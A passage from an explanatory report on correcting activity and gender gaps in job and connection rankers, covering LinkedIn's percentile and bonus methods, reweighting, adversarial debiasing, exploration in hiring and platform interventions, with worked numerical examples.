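| Invitations sent to infrequent members | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations accepted by infrequent members | +4.85% | +2.26% |
| Both measures for frequent members | No significant change | No significant change |

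VentureBeat's report of the launch gave 5.44% and 4.8% for the first method, without explaining the difference.

The gains are modest. If an infrequent member accepted 20 invitations a year through the feature, the better method would add about one more. Accepted invitations rose less than sent ones, which implies that infrequent members accepted the extra invitations about 85% as often as the ones they already got.

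The figures are also averages, so a few members could have gained many invitations while many gained none. LinkedIn has warned against looking only at averages when testing changes to its site, according to Fortune (2020).

Nandy and colleagues conclude that the correction improved the quality of suggestions overall. This is consistent with the model having underestimated infrequent members, because moving lower-scoring people up should have reduced invitations if the original scores had been right. But "no significant change" among frequent members does not rule out a small loss. If they get ten times as many invitations as infrequent members, a 0.6% loss among them would cancel the gain among infrequent members.

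Albert Cui, a LinkedIn product manager, told VentureBeat that the company had expected its changes to the feature to reduce some measures of engagement, but that engagement rose. One change lowered the scores of people with many unanswered invitations. Members sent 1% fewer invitations, and visits by people who received them rose by 1%.

### What the adjustment leaves uncorrected

Grouping people by activity avoids the legal and practical problems of using gender and race data, since a platform always knows who logs in. But it corrects only the part of a gender gap that comes from activity. Suppose the ranker in the invented example also prefers careers more typical of men, so that its top 100 holds 75 men and 25 women. If this favors men as strongly among inactive people as among active ones, ranking people by percentile within their activity group raises the number of women to about 35.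 The ranker's career preference accounts for the other 15 places women would need for an even split.

LinkedIn told VentureBeat that it also planned to check the feature for fairness by age, race and gender. The published results of the experiment do not show how many of the extra invitations went to women.

The method also depends on the label, because it treats viewers' choices as a correct record of who deserved an invitation. Suppose viewers hesitate to invite people with sparse profiles, and invite only the best-matched half of the infrequent members who would make good contacts. A candidate at the 60th percentile of all those good contacts is then at the 20th percentile of those invited, so the adjusted score is 0.20 instead of 0.60.

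Percentiles can also conflict with the outcome test that Yu and Saint-Jacques proposed at LinkedIn, under which people with the same score should have equally good outcomes. If the original scores were accurate, viewers would invite the infrequent member with 0.30 less often than the frequent member with 0.55. Both have 0.80 after the adjustment, so the test would indicate bias against frequent members. When the original scores were accurate, the percentile adjustment is what Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call a product equity measure, but it also corrects an error when infrequent members' scores were too low because the model had seen few of them.

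The case for using percentiles in recruiters' searches is weaker. Marta, Helen and Dean, the accountants whom the ranker scored equally low, would move up together. Dean might get a better offer than the ones that put him off, and Helen would appear in more searches. But Marta, who likes her job, would get messages she doesn't want. Helen can also respond to an invitation to connect when she next logs in, but by then a recruiter may have filled the job.

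### Guaranteeing a minimum number of invitations

LinkedIn later tried a different correction. Acharya and colleagues set a target of at least one expected invitation for each inactive member in a chosen group over the two weeks of data they analysed. They also limited how many inactive members each viewer should see. A program then looked for the suggestions with the highest total score that met both conditions.

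In practice, the program gives each inactive member a personal bonus. The original score was:

score = chance of an invitation × [1 + chance of acceptance × (1 + 2.8 × value of the connection)]

For example, an inactive member with a 10% chance of an invitation, a 50% chance of accepting it, and a connection value of 0.2 scores 0.10 × 1.78, or 0.178. An active member with a 12% chance of an invitation and otherwise the same values scores 0.214. Adding a bonus of 0.5 inside the square brackets raises the inactive member's score to 0.10 × 2.28, or 0.228, which ranks them above the active member. Members who would reach the minimum anyway get little or no bonus.

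Finding the right strength took several attempts.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Members kept the largest bonus they had ever received | Accepted invitations fell among all types of members |
| Strict limits on how many inactive members each viewer should see | Invitations to inactive members rose by up to 900%, but active members' acceptance rate fell by up to 30% |
| A looser limit of 20 per viewer | Accepted invitations rose 4.64% and 1.95% in two groups of inactive members, with no significant change overall |

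In the first version, more than half of the inactive members outranked every active one. The second version failed because the live system used the bonuses but did not enforce the limit. A strict limit makes it harder to give everyone the minimum, so the program raises the bonuses.

LinkedIn extended the third version to almost all members. That version also increased the number of inactive members who returned and kept visiting by 0.17% to 0.27% in the two groups. These gains are small, but they are evidence that ranking people higher can make them more active, as the feedback-loop argument assumes.

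Acharya and colleagues call this their first successful attempt to promote inactive members. They mention two failures, one that moved inactive members up at random and one that added a score for keeping members on the site. They do not mention the percentile method, and their starting formula has no percentile step. LinkedIn may have dropped the method by then, or may never have used it for the people this project was aimed at.

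### Do such corrections last?

Akpinar, Nandy and two colleagues (2022) simulated the effects of fairness interventions over time in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. Three of the four had worked on the percentile method at LinkedIn.

The simulated network has 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group and 35% in a minority. Majority members start with about 30% more connections. At each of 2,500 steps, some members receive a list of 20 suggestions and connect with some of the people on it. A connection is more likely if the viewer already has a large network, if the two share contacts, and if they are similar. Members with larger networks also receive suggestions more often.

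Without a correction, the majority's lead in average connections grew from 30% to 60%. The researchers then tested two corrections:

- **Parity of exposure** gives members of both groups the same average exposure in each list. It cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of members.
- **Parity of utility** gives members of both groups the same average chance of gaining a connection from each list. The majority then made up 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by appearing in a list.

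Although both corrections worked as designed, the gap in average network size still grew, but more slowly. Minority members ended up with only two or three more connections on average than they would have without a correction.

This is because every connection has two ends, a viewer and a person recommended to them, and a rule about who appears in a list can't change who views it. Under parity of utility, the majority held 65.4% of the recommended ends and 68.7% of both ends combined, so it must have held about 72% of the viewers' ends. Majority members looked at suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw.

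How serious this is depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio between the groups' numbers of connections. The ratio matters more for hiring, because a recruiter's chance of reaching someone depends roughly on how that person's network compares with other people's. The majority started with about 71% of all connections. If it received 68.7% of the new ones, its share should have fallen slightly even as the difference in numbers grew, yet Akpinar and colleagues report that its share rose. The discrepancy may arise because the 68.7% is an average that gives quiet and busy periods equal weight.

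They also analysed a simpler model, in which each newcomer connects with one existing member and the groups' shares of connections settle at fixed levels. Suppose people accept 70% of suggestions from their own group and 30% from the other. The minority, 35% of members, ends up with about 32.2% of connections without a correction and 33.3% with parity of exposure. The correction permanently closes about two fifths of the gap between the minority's share of connections and its share of members. Closing the whole gap requires a correction that changes as the network changes, and even that works only if both groups seek out suggestions equally often.

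That last condition is a problem for infrequent members because they seldom look at suggestions. Suppose equal exposure gives a frequent member and an infrequent member 5 new connections each from other people's lists. If the frequent member also makes 10 from their own list and the infrequent member makes 1, their totals are 15 and 6.

These simulations didn't test the percentile method itself, so they are weaker evidence about it. They also assume that well-connected people keep looking for more contacts. Akpinar and colleagues say this needs checking in practice, since someone with a very large network might stop looking and wait for invitations.

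### Later research

Later studies differ on whether gaps grow by themselves. *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (2024) found that different groups' visibility in recommendations became more equal over time in three real social networks. It also found that a very strong tendency to connect either within or outside one's own group can harm fairness in the long run, even when the groups are the same size. It studied recommendation algorithms in general, so it doesn't show whether a correction like LinkedIn's would last.

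In *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026) simulated networks in which a model's suggestions shape the data it is later trained on. They measured the tendency of new links to form within groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary model, it rose from 0.75 to 0.80 when they retrained the model partway through. One method designed for fairness did no better, rising from 0.73 to 0.81, while another, FairDrop, changed little, from 0.63 to 0.61. A correction that looks fair in a first test can therefore behave differently a few rounds later. These results bear only indirectly on less active members, because linking within groups is not the same as having a small network.

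*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that platforms should treat fairness as a long-term target. A system might give a disadvantaged group extra exposure for a while so that its members stay engaged, even though immediate results would be somewhat worse. A platform could do this for infrequent members by tracking the difference in network size between them and more active members, and increasing the extra exposure whenever the difference grew.

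When inactive members filled the top of the list in LinkedIn's failed versions, viewers sent fewer invitations, which suggests that beyond some point, extra exposure would bring inactive members fewer connections. Acharya and colleagues reported on invitations, visits and new connections, but not on whether the difference in network size between active and inactive members narrowed.

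## Can the training data be corrected for people it rarely covers?

The training data can be corrected only in part. A platform with a few records of less active people can count those records more heavily, but this does nothing for people with no records, and it can backfire if active and inactive members of a group differ. Making gender hard for a model to infer narrows some gaps and makes the model only slightly less accurate, but it also removes useful information. The missing records can come only from deliberately choosing people about whom little is known. On one company's past applications, this method picked more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters had, and it was estimated to pick far more people whom the company would hire. Apart from one kind of weighting at LinkedIn, researchers have tried these methods only on past records or in simulations.

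### Counting rare records more heavily

**Inverse propensity weighting** gives each record a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, which is the chance that it would be in the data. The platform estimates the propensity for each kind of candidate and then trains its ranker with the weights, so an error on a record with a weight of 5 counts as much as five errors on records with a weight of 1.

Suppose a platform has recorded outcomes for 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with the same profile. Each man's record gets a weight of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8) and each woman's a weight of 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). Each group's records then count as 100 people, as on the platform. If 24 of the recorded men and 10 of the recorded women answered a recruiter positively, the raw rate is 34%. The weighted rate is 40%, which is correct if the recorded people are typical of their groups.

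The price is precision. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

200² ÷ (80 × 1.25² + 20 × 5²) = 40,000 ÷ 625 = 64

The 100 records therefore carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Changing one woman's answer would move the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, while changing one man's would move it by 0.6. This loss matters little on a platform with millions of records, but estimates for rare occupations would become unstable.

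Weights based on activity would target rarely covered people more accurately than weights based on gender. A woman who logs in every day is probably about as well recorded as a man who does, so her record doesn't need to count five times.

Search engines give more weight to clicks on lower-ranked results because users are less likely to look at them. Ovaisi and colleagues describe a common formula in which the chance that a user looked at the result in place r is (1/r)^η, where η measures how steeply attention falls. If η is 1, a click in tenth place counts ten times as much as a click in first place. LinkedIn's percentile adjustment for connection suggestions used similar weights for invitations from lower places.

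### When the weights mislead

A candidate who never appears in the results has no record to weight. Very small propensities also make the estimates unstable. If a platform has a record for only one of 100 inactive women, her record gets a weight of 100 and her answer stands for all of them. Engineers often cap such weights, which steadies the estimates but brings back some of the bias.

Weighting also assumes that recorded and unrecorded people with the same weight are alike. In the example, half of the 20 recorded women answered positively. Suppose that only a quarter of the 80 unrecorded women would have done so, perhaps because many are content in their jobs. The true rate is then 30% for women and, if the recorded men are typical, 30% overall. Weighting would therefore raise the estimate from 34% to 40%, increasing the error from four points to ten.

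The platform couldn't detect this error from its own records, since they lack the 80 women's answers. It would have to contact some of those women and wait for replies.

### Estimating who gets shown

Economists have a different method for incomplete records. James Heckman developed it in the 1970s for problems such as estimating how education affects wages when only people with jobs have a wage. Ovaisi and colleagues adapted it to search results in four steps:

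1. Take every result that matched a query, shown or not, and estimate the chance that the search engine would show it.
2. Turn that chance into a correction term, which is larger for results that were unlikely to be shown.
3. Train a model to predict clicks on the shown results, with the correction term as an extra input.
4. Rank results by the predicted chance of a click.

The correction term is called the inverse Mills ratio:

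φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the estimated chance that a result is shown, based on a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The term is about 0.11 for a result with a 95% chance of being shown, 0.80 for a 50% chance and 2.06 for a 5% chance.

An unlikely result probably reached the list because of something missing from the data, and this hidden factor may also affect whether people click. In hiring, an unlikely candidate might appear near the top because she once worked with the recruiter's colleagues, and the recruiter might write to her for the same reason. Without the correction term, the model would attribute the recruiter's message to something in her profile, such as her job title.

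Unlike weighting, this method draws information from people who were never shown, because its first step includes them. But it needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that the hidden factors follow a bell curve, and it is much more reliable if something affects who is shown without affecting the outcome. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both models, so their correction depends heavily on the assumed curve. On a hiring platform, login frequency would not serve this purpose, because it affects replies as well as rank. The number of pages a recruiter happened to read might, because it depends more on the recruiter than on the candidate.

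Ovaisi and colleagues tested the Heckman method on Yahoo search data, using experts' relevance ratings and simulated clicks. When attention fell slowly down the list, the Heckman method placed relevant results higher than weighting did. When attention fell steeply, weighting did better on a smaller dataset and worse on a larger one. In tests where 10% of the clicks landed on irrelevant results and users saw no more than about 15 results, weighting did worse than no correction. It could have the same problem on hiring platforms, where replies are a noisy sign of suitability. But the researchers knew exactly how attention fell and which results were relevant, information that hiring platforms don't have.

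### Making gender harder to infer

**Adversarial training** is meant to remove the traces of gender that a ranker can pick up from other data. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, tested it on a job recommender developed with France's public employment service. The system was trained on about 242,000 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region and had no gender field.

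Two models are trained against each other. The recommender turns each pairing of a job seeker and a vacancy into a list of numbers, from which it predicts whether the employer will hire that person. A second model, the adversary, predicts the job seeker's gender from the same numbers. The recommender is penalised when the adversary predicts gender accurately, so it learns to produce numbers that predict hires but reveal little about gender.

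The table compares the system without a penalty to the system with the weakest and strongest penalties the researchers tried. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the system's top 20 suggestions included the job they got. The gaps compare the top suggestion for women with the top suggestion for men.

| | No penalty | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
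| Accuracy for women | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Adversary's success at guessing gender | – | 85% | 53% |
| Pay | 1.2% lower for women | 0.1% lower | 0.1% lower |
| Weekly hours | 1.9 fewer for women | 0.4 fewer | 0.3 fewer |
| Jobs in male-dominated occupations | 23.6 points fewer for women | 4.5 points fewer | 4.7 points fewer |

The weakest penalty achieved almost all of the reduction in the gaps, although the adversary could still guess gender correctly 85% of the time. The strongest penalty lowered this to 53%, the same score as always guessing "woman", since women made up 53% of the people hired. Hiding gender more thoroughly made the model less accurate and barely changed the gaps, so how well a model hides gender is a poor measure of how equally it treats women and men.

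With the strongest penalty, the top 20 suggestions included the person's eventual job for 18 fewer women per 1,000 and 13 fewer men per 1,000. These figures may overstate the harm, because accuracy here means agreement with past hires. If habit or prejudice shaped some of those hires, a suggestion counted as an error could be a better one. It could also be a job that nobody wants. Bied and colleagues note that job seekers may ignore suggestions too far from what they are looking for, and that finding out requires asking them.

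### What disappears along with gender

The adversary penalizes useful traces of gender as well as unfair ones. Before the penalty, women's top suggestions had 1.9 fewer weekly hours than men's. Bied and colleagues found a gap of only 0.7 hours between women and men with similar search criteria and qualifications, so the other 1.2 hours reflected things such as a stated wish for part-time work. The strongest penalty shrank those 1.2 hours to about 0.2. As a result, someone who asked for 20 hours a week because of her children may have seen more full-time jobs.

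Bied and colleagues suggest that the original system predicted women's jobs better than men's because women gave more weight to distance, which made their choices more predictable. If a preference for short commutes reveals gender, the penalty discourages the system from using that preference, which could be why accuracy fell further for women.

In a ranker for employers, the penalty would discourage the use of login frequency if women log in less, which might be what the platform wants. It would also discourage the use of any qualification more common among one gender, such as midwifery training, even in a search for midwives. The penalty does not change the label, so a ranker trained on replies would still favour people who reply often.

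### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A ranker that always picks the candidates with the best predictions gets new data mostly on people like those already in its training data. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an alternative in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

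Their method belongs to a family called contextual bandits, named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines must choose between the one that has paid best so far and one he has hardly tried. Li and colleagues scored applicants in the same spirit:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Estimates are more uncertain for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics are rare in the records. Suppose each applicant's score is their estimate plus a bonus of twice its uncertainty. An applicant with an estimate of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores 0.34. A less familiar applicant with an estimate of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.08 scores 0.41 and gets the interview. As outcomes for similar applicants come in, the uncertainty and the bonus shrink. If those applicants turn out to be weak, the estimates fall too.

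The researchers trained the model on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then used it to select among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, with the same number of interviews each month as the company had held. They compared its selections with those of the company's recruiters and of a standard model that used the estimate alone.

| Selected for interview by | Recruiters | Estimate alone | Estimate plus bonus |
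|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the model with the bonus raised it well above their share of applicants. Both models picked more women than the recruiters did, so a standard model does not disadvantage every group that is a minority in its data.

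The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues calculated the rates with inverse propensity weighting and checked the two assumptions it depends on. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so if recruiters had relied on information missing from the data, the strictest recruiters' choices should have done best in interviews. They did no better than the lenient recruiters' choices. The researchers also confirmed that everyone the models picked had a real chance of being picked by a recruiter.

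These checks make the result more convincing than weighting would be on a platform where recruiters see only the top of a list. But a hire is still the company's judgement, so any prejudice among its interviewers remains in the data.

The bonus seems to lower the hiring rate, since the standard model's estimated rate was five points higher. By the end of the 16 months the two rates were about the same, but the monthly figures are too noisy to show a trend.

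Li and colleagues also tried the bonus without any information on race, ethnicity or gender. Black or Hispanic applicants then made up 14% of those chosen, and the hiring rate was slightly lower. This version carries less legal risk, because race no longer adds directly to anyone's score. A quota that made the standard model match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants did much worse, cutting its hiring rate to about 10%. With so few interviews per batch, the quota meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time, however many strong ones had applied. LinkedIn's gender correction also enforces proportions in every search, but usually over much longer lists.

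### Would this help inactive candidates?

The study shows what exploration can do for people who applied and whom the company could interview. The model could learn only from the applicants it picked whom the company had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it got only five outcomes. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates stayed high, and so did the bonus it gave them. A live system would learn faster, and the share of applicants chosen for their rarity would probably fall sooner than in the study.

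The evidence that the bonus speeds up learning comes from simulations. In one, Li and colleagues gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The model with the bonus detected the improvement much earlier than the standard model, which selected so few Black applicants that it got little data on them.

Inactive candidates pose a harder problem. A company learns a lot about an applicant from an interview, but a platform may learn nothing about a candidate's interest from a recruiter's message. Suppose a platform tries to learn about Helen, the accountant who opens the site once a month, by showing her to ten recruiters. Five write to her and get no answer that week. These new records strengthen the ranker's prediction that she is a poor prospect. Exploration fills gaps in the data but doesn't correct a label that treats a slow reply as a refusal.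 The platform would also have to count late replies and leave unread messages out of the training data.

Giving one of the 25 places on each first page to an inactive person could have little effect on recruiters. In the invented search with 1,000 equally qualified people, 675 were inactive, so it would take 675 such searches to show each of them once. That many searches would happen quickly for a common occupation but slowly for a rare one.

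Doing inexpensive checks before expensive ones could further reduce the cost of exploration. In *Making the Cut*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) designed bandit methods that divide a budget between résumé reviews, phone interviews and visits. In simulations with data from a large American graduate programme in computer science, the methods either chose better applicants than the existing process or spent less.

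### Ranking when the model knows one group better

A platform can also allow for uncertainty when it ranks candidates. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) uses the example of a university with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The university knows a lot about the 10,000 applicants in the majority group, and its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It knows little about the remaining 2,000 applicants, so the model gives each of them a 10% chance. The predictions are right on average, so about 200 people in the smaller group are qualified.

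If staff read applications in order of predicted chance, they fill the 500 places after about 556 applications, all from the majority group. They never read the applications of the 200 qualified people in the smaller group. The model's predictions are accurate for the smaller group as a whole, but they don't identify which 200 people in it are qualified.

Rastogi and Joachims propose ranking candidates so that, at every point in the list, reviewers have seen the same fraction of each group's qualified people. Their algorithm sorts each group by predicted chance of being qualified. It then fills each place with whichever group's top remaining person leaves the two fractions closest together.

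In the university example, staff would need to reach 42% of the qualified people in each group to fill 500 places. They would read about 462 applications from the majority group and 840 from the smaller one, or 1,302 in all. That is more than twice as many as before, but still far fewer than the roughly 5,000 they would need to read in random order. Re-ranking to match the applicant pool would give the smaller group only one place in six.

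The extra work is not always so large. In simulations with a big difference in uncertainty, the researchers' method kept about 86% of the advantage that ranking by predicted chance had over random order. They also tested it on Amazon search results and on American census records, where the task was to find people earning more than $50,000. They did not test it on hiring.

LinkedIn's percentile adjustment is meant to meet essentially the same condition, but it calculates percentiles from past successes, while this method uses the model's predictions. To apply this method to frequent and infrequent members, a platform would need predictions that are right on average for infrequent members, which is hard to ensure when their outcomes are missing. The method also assumes that reviewers learn the truth about an applicant by reading the application. Like LinkedIn's re-ranking, it keeps the order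 of candidates within each group.

### Old and missing ratings on freelance platforms

On freelance platforms, workers who take few jobs collect few ratings from clients, and those ratings may be old. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020), a preliminary theoretical paper, shows how this can lead to a lasting difference between two groups with the same abilities.

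In their model, workers are either good or poor and sometimes change from one to the other. Each job gives the platform a chance to correct a rating that has become wrong. The chance that a well-rated worker really is good is:

1 − δ ÷ (2δ + hα)

Suppose workers change at a rate of 0.1 a month, and each job has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. Then 92% of well-rated workers are good in a group where they get two jobs a month, but only 78% are good in a group where they get one job every two months. Clients who understand this will prefer the busier group even when the ratings are identical, which keeps that group busier.

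Che and colleagues start the loop with a shift in clients' attention, but an activity gap could start it too. If women on a platform take fewer jobs because they care for relatives, clients will learn less from a woman's good rating than from a man's. Che and colleagues also find that the unequal outcome can appear when clients and workers become able to find each other more easily, so a better search tool will not necessarily prevent it. They have no data on how often this happens in real markets.

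Ratings can also be unfair when they are new. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) simulated a platform with 40 workers. Half belong to a group that clients sometimes rate badly for good work. Workers choose whether to make an effort, and the platform shows each client a list of 20 workers.

When the platform gave more places to well-rated workers, clients got better service, but beyond a certain point the disadvantaged group earned less relative to the other. This tradeoff almost disappeared when the platform reserved some of those places for well-rated members of the disadvantaged group. The best number of reserved places was three out of 20 if clients wrongly gave a bad rating to 15% of that group's good work, and nine if they did so half the time. Clients were hardly affected, because the reserved places still went to well-rated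 people. Reserving places also helped when the platform had only a rough idea of how biased the ratings were.

The model doesn't cover inactivity directly, because a worker's rating depends only on the last job, however long ago that was, and workers neither join nor leave. Reserving places for well-rated people also doesn't help someone with no rating. Smit and Santos describe an earlier model by Monachou and Ashlagi that includes newcomers. In that model, some employers wrongly assume that minority workers without reviews are less likely to be skilled, so they hire fewer of them, and the reviews that would correct the mistake arrive more slowly. Reserving a few places for people with no ratings or only old ones would bring in new ratings, much as Li and colleagues' bonus brought in interview results.

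### Moving from past records to live platforms

LinkedIn used its position weights on live traffic in its connection suggestions and as part of the percentile adjustment, so their separate effect on candidates is unknown. Bied and colleagues used data on past hires, and the French employment service was not using the system they audited. Li and colleagues found no reports of any company using a bandit method in hiring.

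Past records can't show how recruiters would react to candidates they have rarely seen. When LinkedIn pushed too many inactive members to the top of its connection suggestions, members sent fewer invitations. Recruiters might likewise skip candidates whom a ranker put on the first page to learn more about them. The closest evidence from real workplaces, which involves no algorithm, is research cited by Li and colleagues in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. We would expect this if employers had been underestimating people they seldom hired.

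## Can platforms reduce the activity gap itself?

Platforms can narrow the gap somewhat, and some of the best-supported measures require nothing from job seekers. When LinkedIn showed members how many people had already applied for a job, women finished more applications, while the number men finished barely changed. Notifications bring back people who seldom visit, but advice that requires signing up doesn't reach most of them. These experiments measured applications, visits or matches, not positions in recruiters' search results, so any effect on which candidates employers see is an inference.

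### Showing how many people have applied

*The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) analyses an experiment that LinkedIn ran for 16 days in March 2012 on 2.3 million members who were looking at job adverts. A random quarter saw how many people had already applied or, for jobs that took applications on the employer's own site, how many had clicked to start an application. The rest saw no number. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for the first job each member viewed.

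| | Rate without the number | Effect on everyone | Effect on women | Effect on men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started an application on the employer's site | 9.6% | +0.35 | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| Started an application on LinkedIn | 10.6% | +0.21 | +0.30 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Finished an application on LinkedIn | 2.5% | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Without the number, men were about 0.5 percentage points more likely than women to finish an application for the same job. The number reduced that gap by about a third. The evidence is moderate because the effects on women and men differed by a statistically significant amount for finished applications, but not for either kind of started application.

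Seeing the number mostly affected people who would otherwise have applied for nothing during the 16 days. Among members who applied for at least one job, those who saw it started no more applications than those who did not. This matters for rankers that reward recent activity, because one application turns an inactive member into an active one.

Gee also reports that seeing the number made women 11.7 points more likely to start an application on an employer's site when the job mostly attracted men. Much of this very large effect is probably an artefact of how she selected the jobs. She counted a job as masculine if men made up more than 80% of the applicants who had not seen the number, so she chose these jobs partly because few women in that group had applied. Women who saw the number would have seemed keener on the same jobs even if it had no effect.

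It is unclear why showing the number of applicants works. Gee found no consistent difference between high and low numbers, and a larger effect on newer members for two of the three outcomes. She suggests that any extra information makes people more comfortable about applying. In *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) drew a different conclusion from three experiments on a large job platform. Showing the number also raised applications in their study, but it shifted them towards jobs with few applicants, which suggests that job seekers were avoiding competition. A seminar abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, reports that applications to jobs with few or no applicants rose by 0.9% to 6.4%, depending on the experiment.

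### Reaching people who seldom visit

LinkedIn also checks whether changes to its site widen the gap between its most and least active members. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, explain that the company does this with the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ mean of x

Here x is a measure of activity, such as a member's visits, and ε is how much the company dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when everyone is equally active. Suppose ε is 0.5, and one member visits once a month while another visits nine times. The mean is five visits. The mean of the square roots of 1 and 9 is 2, which gives 4 when squared, so the index is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. If a new feature changes the visits to two and eight, the index falls to 0.1, but an experiment that compared only averages would show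 no effect because the mean is still five.

LinkedIn applied this test to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Notifications had a strong effect because they bring the least active members back to the site. In one experiment, LinkedIn sent new members one or two notifications in their first week. Many of them had previously received none. Average activity rose and inequality fell. Making the site faster and more reliable also helped the least active members most, perhaps because they have slower phones and connections.

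Another successful feature, Instant Job Notifications, notified active job seekers of suitable jobs within minutes of an employer posting them. It raised activity more among members with weak networks than among well-connected ones. Saint-Jacques and colleagues say this is because people with weak networks are less likely to hear about a job from someone they know, and because some members, possibly women more often than men, hold back when a job already has applicants. LinkedIn multiplied its published figures for this feature by a random number to keep them confidential, so the size of the effect is unknown.

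The inequality index can fall without less active people gaining anything. Bundling notifications for the most active members also reduced inequality, although it did not benefit anyone else. An experiment limited to active job seekers can make them more equal to each other while widening their lead over people who have stopped looking. LinkedIn therefore also estimates each change's effect on its whole membership.

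LinkedIn's product managers must consider a feature's effect on inequality, but they may launch it even if it increases inequality in the test, according to *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020).

Under its 90-day rule, CareerBuilder stopped emailing the people who had been away longest, which is the opposite of what LinkedIn's results support.

### Advice and training

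Training can help people who don't know how to use a platform. In *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities* (2022), Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues report a randomised trial in South Africa that added lessons on joining and using LinkedIn to courses for unemployed people. Employment at the end of the course was seven percentage points higher for those who got the lessons, an increase of about 10%, and the effect lasted at least a year. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to participants using LinkedIn to learn about employers. The trial is therefore good evidence that LinkedIn is useful to people who learn to use it, but weak evidence that the lessons moved anyone up in recruiters' searches.

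Platforms can also help people write their résumés. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a trial involving 480,948 people on an online labour market. Some job seekers received software that improved the writing in their résumés, and this increased hiring. The trial concerned writing quality, but a platform could use similar software to ask people about skills they have left out, which would bring some of them into the qualified pool.

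Voluntary help can miss most of the people it is offered to. France's public employment service emailed job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region an offer of personal job recommendations. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports that 18,947 of 102,314 people accepted in 2022, and 30,973 of 150,000 in 2023. About four in five did not accept, although the service had invited only people who were actively seeking work. People who rarely open such emails probably also have the least recorded activity, so an offer like this could widen the gap between active and inactive people.

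Advice can also affect job seekers unequally. In a randomised trial reported in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), suggesting suitable occupations raised applications to advertised jobs by 11% among job seekers who were optimistic about their prospects. Pessimistic job seekers did not apply for more advertised jobs, but they sent about 90% more spontaneous applications (those to employers that haven't advertised a job), from a low base. A platform that counted only applications to advertised jobs would miss the pessimists' extra applications and could then rank these job seekers lower.

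### Recruiting users and rewording adverts

LinkedIn's competitors Monster and CareerBuilder told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that they took other approaches. Monster tried to sign up people from varied backgrounds, and CareerBuilder used its data to teach employers how to remove bias from their adverts.

Signing up more women raises their number in the results but does little about the activity gap. In the invented search with 500 men and 500 women, 200 men and 125 women were active, and the top 100 had about 38 women. If the platform signs up 100 more women who are as active as the others, 150 of the 600 women are active and the top 100 has about 43 women. But women's share of the pool also rises, so their skew only moves from −0.26 to −0.24. Women's average chance of a place in the top 100 falls from 7.7% to 7.1%.

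Rewording adverts can affect the activity gap itself because it changes who applies. Irina Novoselsky, then CareerBuilder's chief executive, said that noticeably fewer women apply when an advert contains the word "rockstar", though she gave no figures. Gee describes two field experiments that support the idea that adverts affect who applies. Flory and colleagues advertised an office assistant's job in 16 cities and found that women were less likely to apply when the advert used more male-oriented wording or hinted at competitive or uncertain pay. Samek advertised a temporary administrative job and found that competitive pay put off women more than men. Each study covered only one type of job, and both varied the pay as well, which an employer can't change by editing the text.

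Advising employers also works only if they take the advice. Monster alone listed five to six million jobs at a time. The two companies merged in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025, so their 2021 statements are weak evidence of what either site does now.

### Telling recruiters who is missing

LinkedIn's "Diversity Nudges" aimed to change recruiters' behaviour instead. When a search returned an unbalanced mix of women and men, a notice showed the recruiter the ratio and suggested other skills, locations or companies to add to the search (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). In a demonstration for HR Brew (2022), a search for software engineers returned 20% women, and adding a suggested location raised this to 35%.

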